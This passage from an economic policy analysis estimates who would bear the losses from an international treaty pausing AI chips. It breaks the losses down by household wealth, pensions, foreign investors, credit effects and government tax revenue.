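| Poorer half | $0.1 trillion | less than 1 percent |
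| US pension plans | $3 trillion | 15 percent |
| Foreign investors | $5 trillion | 25 percent |

The United States has about 134 million households, so those in the richest 1 percent would lose an average of $4.5 million each and those in the poorer half about $2,000 each, not counting pensions. Households in the richest 0.1 percent would lose about $21 million each, which is only about a tenth of their wealth. *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts their average wealth at more than $200 million.

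The rich would also lose a larger share of their wealth. The richest 1 percent hold 32.5 percent of household wealth and the poorer half hold 2.3 percent, as Beren reported in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026). On the figures above, the richest 1 percent would lose 9 to 10 percent of their wealth, and the poorer half about 3 percent.

These estimates may somewhat exaggerate the concentration because the Federal Reserve's household figures appear to include privately owned companies, which mostly belong to rich families and would not all suffer in an AI crash. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* also explains that researchers survey households only every three years and forecast from the latest survey. But founders, employees and venture investors own a large part of the labs, so the losses on those shares would be more concentrated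 than the table suggests.

### Pensions and index funds

Pension losses would reach many more people. In plans such as 401(k) accounts, workers choose their investments and bear any losses themselves. The richest 1 percent hold only about 12 percent of the savings in these plans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements* and a companion series for the richest 0.1 percent. Private plans of this kind held $7.8 trillion of shares in March 2026.

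Traditional pensions promise a fixed income, so a fall in share prices leaves the employer with a shortfall. State and local government plans held $4.1 trillion of shares in June 2026. If these fell by 27.8 percent, the plans would lose $1.1 trillion. Unless prices recovered, taxpayers would probably have to make up much of the loss over many years, through higher taxes or worse public services.

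Many savers own shares in AI companies without having chosen them. An index fund buys every company in an index in proportion to its market value, and the Magnificent Seven make up about 35 percent of the US stock market, according to Ramzanali. A worker with $70,000 of a $100,000 retirement account in an S&P 500 fund would lose $19,460 at first and still be down $12,320 after a year, based on McCluskey's figures. Someone who had just retired might have to sell before prices recovered, while a 30-year-old could wait.

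Share prices could take many years to recover. In the dot-com crash, seven in ten 401(k) accounts lost at least a fifth of their value, and the Nasdaq took 15 years to return to its peak.

Share ownership is widespread but very unequal. About 62 percent of Americans told Gallup in 2025 that they owned stocks, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*. Opponents of a treaty could truthfully say that it would cost most Americans money, but supporters could correctly reply that the richest tenth would bear most of the losses.

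### Foreign investors

In June 2025, foreign investors held $3.1 trillion of shares in US makers of computers and electronics, a group that includes the chipmakers. That was 19 percent of the US equities they held outside investment funds, more than in any other industry.

The largest holdings were in the Cayman Islands ($2.2 trillion), Canada and Britain (about $2.1 trillion each), Ireland ($1.5 trillion), Luxembourg ($1.4 trillion) and Japan ($1.2 trillion). Many investment funds are registered in the Cayman Islands, Ireland and Luxembourg for tax or legal reasons, so their final owners often live elsewhere, sometimes in the United States. Governments and central banks held about 11 percent of the foreign total, including the shares of sovereign wealth funds. Private investors, including pension savers, held the rest.

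This affects who would have to agree to a treaty. Canadian, British and Japanese savers would bear part of the losses on shares in American companies, even if their countries had few AI chips. Their governments might ask for compensation but would have little say over how the United States and China divided it.

### Lower spending and tighter credit

Economists commonly estimate that households cut their yearly spending by 2 to 4 cents for each dollar they lose on shares. If Americans lost $15 trillion, they would spend $300 billion to $600 billion less a year, about 1 to 2 percent of US GDP. The lower figure is more likely if most of the loss falls on rich people, who can keep spending by saving less. But Ramzanali notes that consumer spending increasingly depends on the rich.

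Some of these losses would erase gains that people had only just made. American households held shares worth $64.8 trillion, directly and indirectly, in March 2026, and Megaw reports that the value of their shares rose by $10.7 trillion over the next three months. Losing $15 trillion after that rise would take households back to about where they were in mid-2025. Spending might fall less if they had not yet adjusted to being richer.

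Households are unusually exposed to the stock market. Shares made up a record 33 percent of their wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent at the peak of the dot-com boom, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

Ending data center construction would also eliminate jobs. Ramzanali reports that AI-related investment accounted for more than 90 percent of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. The danger to American workers is smaller than that figure implies, because much of the equipment is imported and some of the lost work would be in Taiwan and South Korea. Builders, electricians and equipment suppliers near planned sites would still lose income, and few of them own enough shares to have gained much from the boom.

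It's less clear whether the damage would spread through the banks. Ramzanali says the losses could stay mainly in technology, as in 2000, when 200,000 people in Silicon Valley lost their jobs. Or losses on AI debt could make lenders cut credit to everyone, as in 2008, when nearly 9 million Americans lost their jobs. He thinks the second outcome is a real danger, because much of the new debt is hard to trace and private lenders get their money from pension funds, life insurers and retirement accounts.

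McCluskey's model is closer to the first possibility, because companies outside AI recover within a year. If a credit shortage kept them 12 percent down, the total loss after a year would be $16.7 trillion instead of $12.7 trillion, and ordinary businesses and their workers would bear far more of it. A government planning a treaty could reduce this risk by lending to banks or compensating the owners of destroyed chips, but taxpayers would then bear part of the loss.

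In late 2025 the International Monetary Fund warned of an AI crash from another cause, saying that disappointing results could make technology shares fall abruptly and end the investment boom. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the IMF's former chief economist Gita Gopinath estimated that a crash on the scale of the dot-com collapse would cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors $15 trillion.

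Her figure for American households is about a third of the value of the shares they held in mid-2025. The foreign figure is three-quarters of the value of the US shares that foreigners held, so it probably includes losses in other countries' stock markets. McCluskey's $20 trillion covers only the American market. The AI boom has also pushed up shares in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, so the worldwide loss from a pause could be well above his figure.

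### What governments would lose in tax

A company can usually deduct the remaining cost of destroyed equipment from its taxable profit. At the 21 percent US federal tax rate on company profits, the $300 billion to $570 billion in write-downs estimated earlier for the biggest technology companies would seem to reduce their taxes by $63 billion to $120 billion.

The real reduction would be much smaller. Since early 2025, US law has allowed companies to deduct the full price of most new equipment as soon as they start using it. A company that has already deducted a chip's cost can't deduct it again when a government destroys the chip, even if its shareholder accounts still carry the chip at some value.

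The government would instead lose the tax on what the chip would have earned. If Alphabet lost $114 billion to $271 billion of income from its existing chips, tax revenue would fall by about $24 billion to $57 billion over several years, so taxpayers would in effect bear about a fifth of the loss. They would bear little of the loss at a company such as OpenAI, which has no profits to tax.

A ban on new chips could leave tax revenue almost unchanged at first. If Nvidia lost $288 billion of yearly profit, it would pay up to $60 billion less in tax. But hyperscalers buy about $240 billion of Nvidia's data center products a year. Without those purchases to deduct, they could owe about $50 billion more. In later years the government would lose the tax on whatever those chips would have earned.

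Tax revenue from investors could fall faster. People pay capital gains tax when they sell shares for more than they paid, and they can subtract their losses from their gains. After the dot-com crash, federal revenue from this tax fell by about 60 percent, from $127 billion in 2000 to $49 billion in 2002. Losses inside retirement accounts would not reduce tax bills in the same way, because people don't pay capital gains tax on those accounts.

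States that tax capital gains as ordinary income would also suffer, because so few people pay most of the tax. In Oregon, the top 1 percent receive 58 percent of capital gains, according to Megaw. California probably has the most to lose, since many of the founders and employees of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic live there. Unlike the federal government, it has to balance its budget, so a fall in AI shares could soon lead to cuts in services for people who never owned any.
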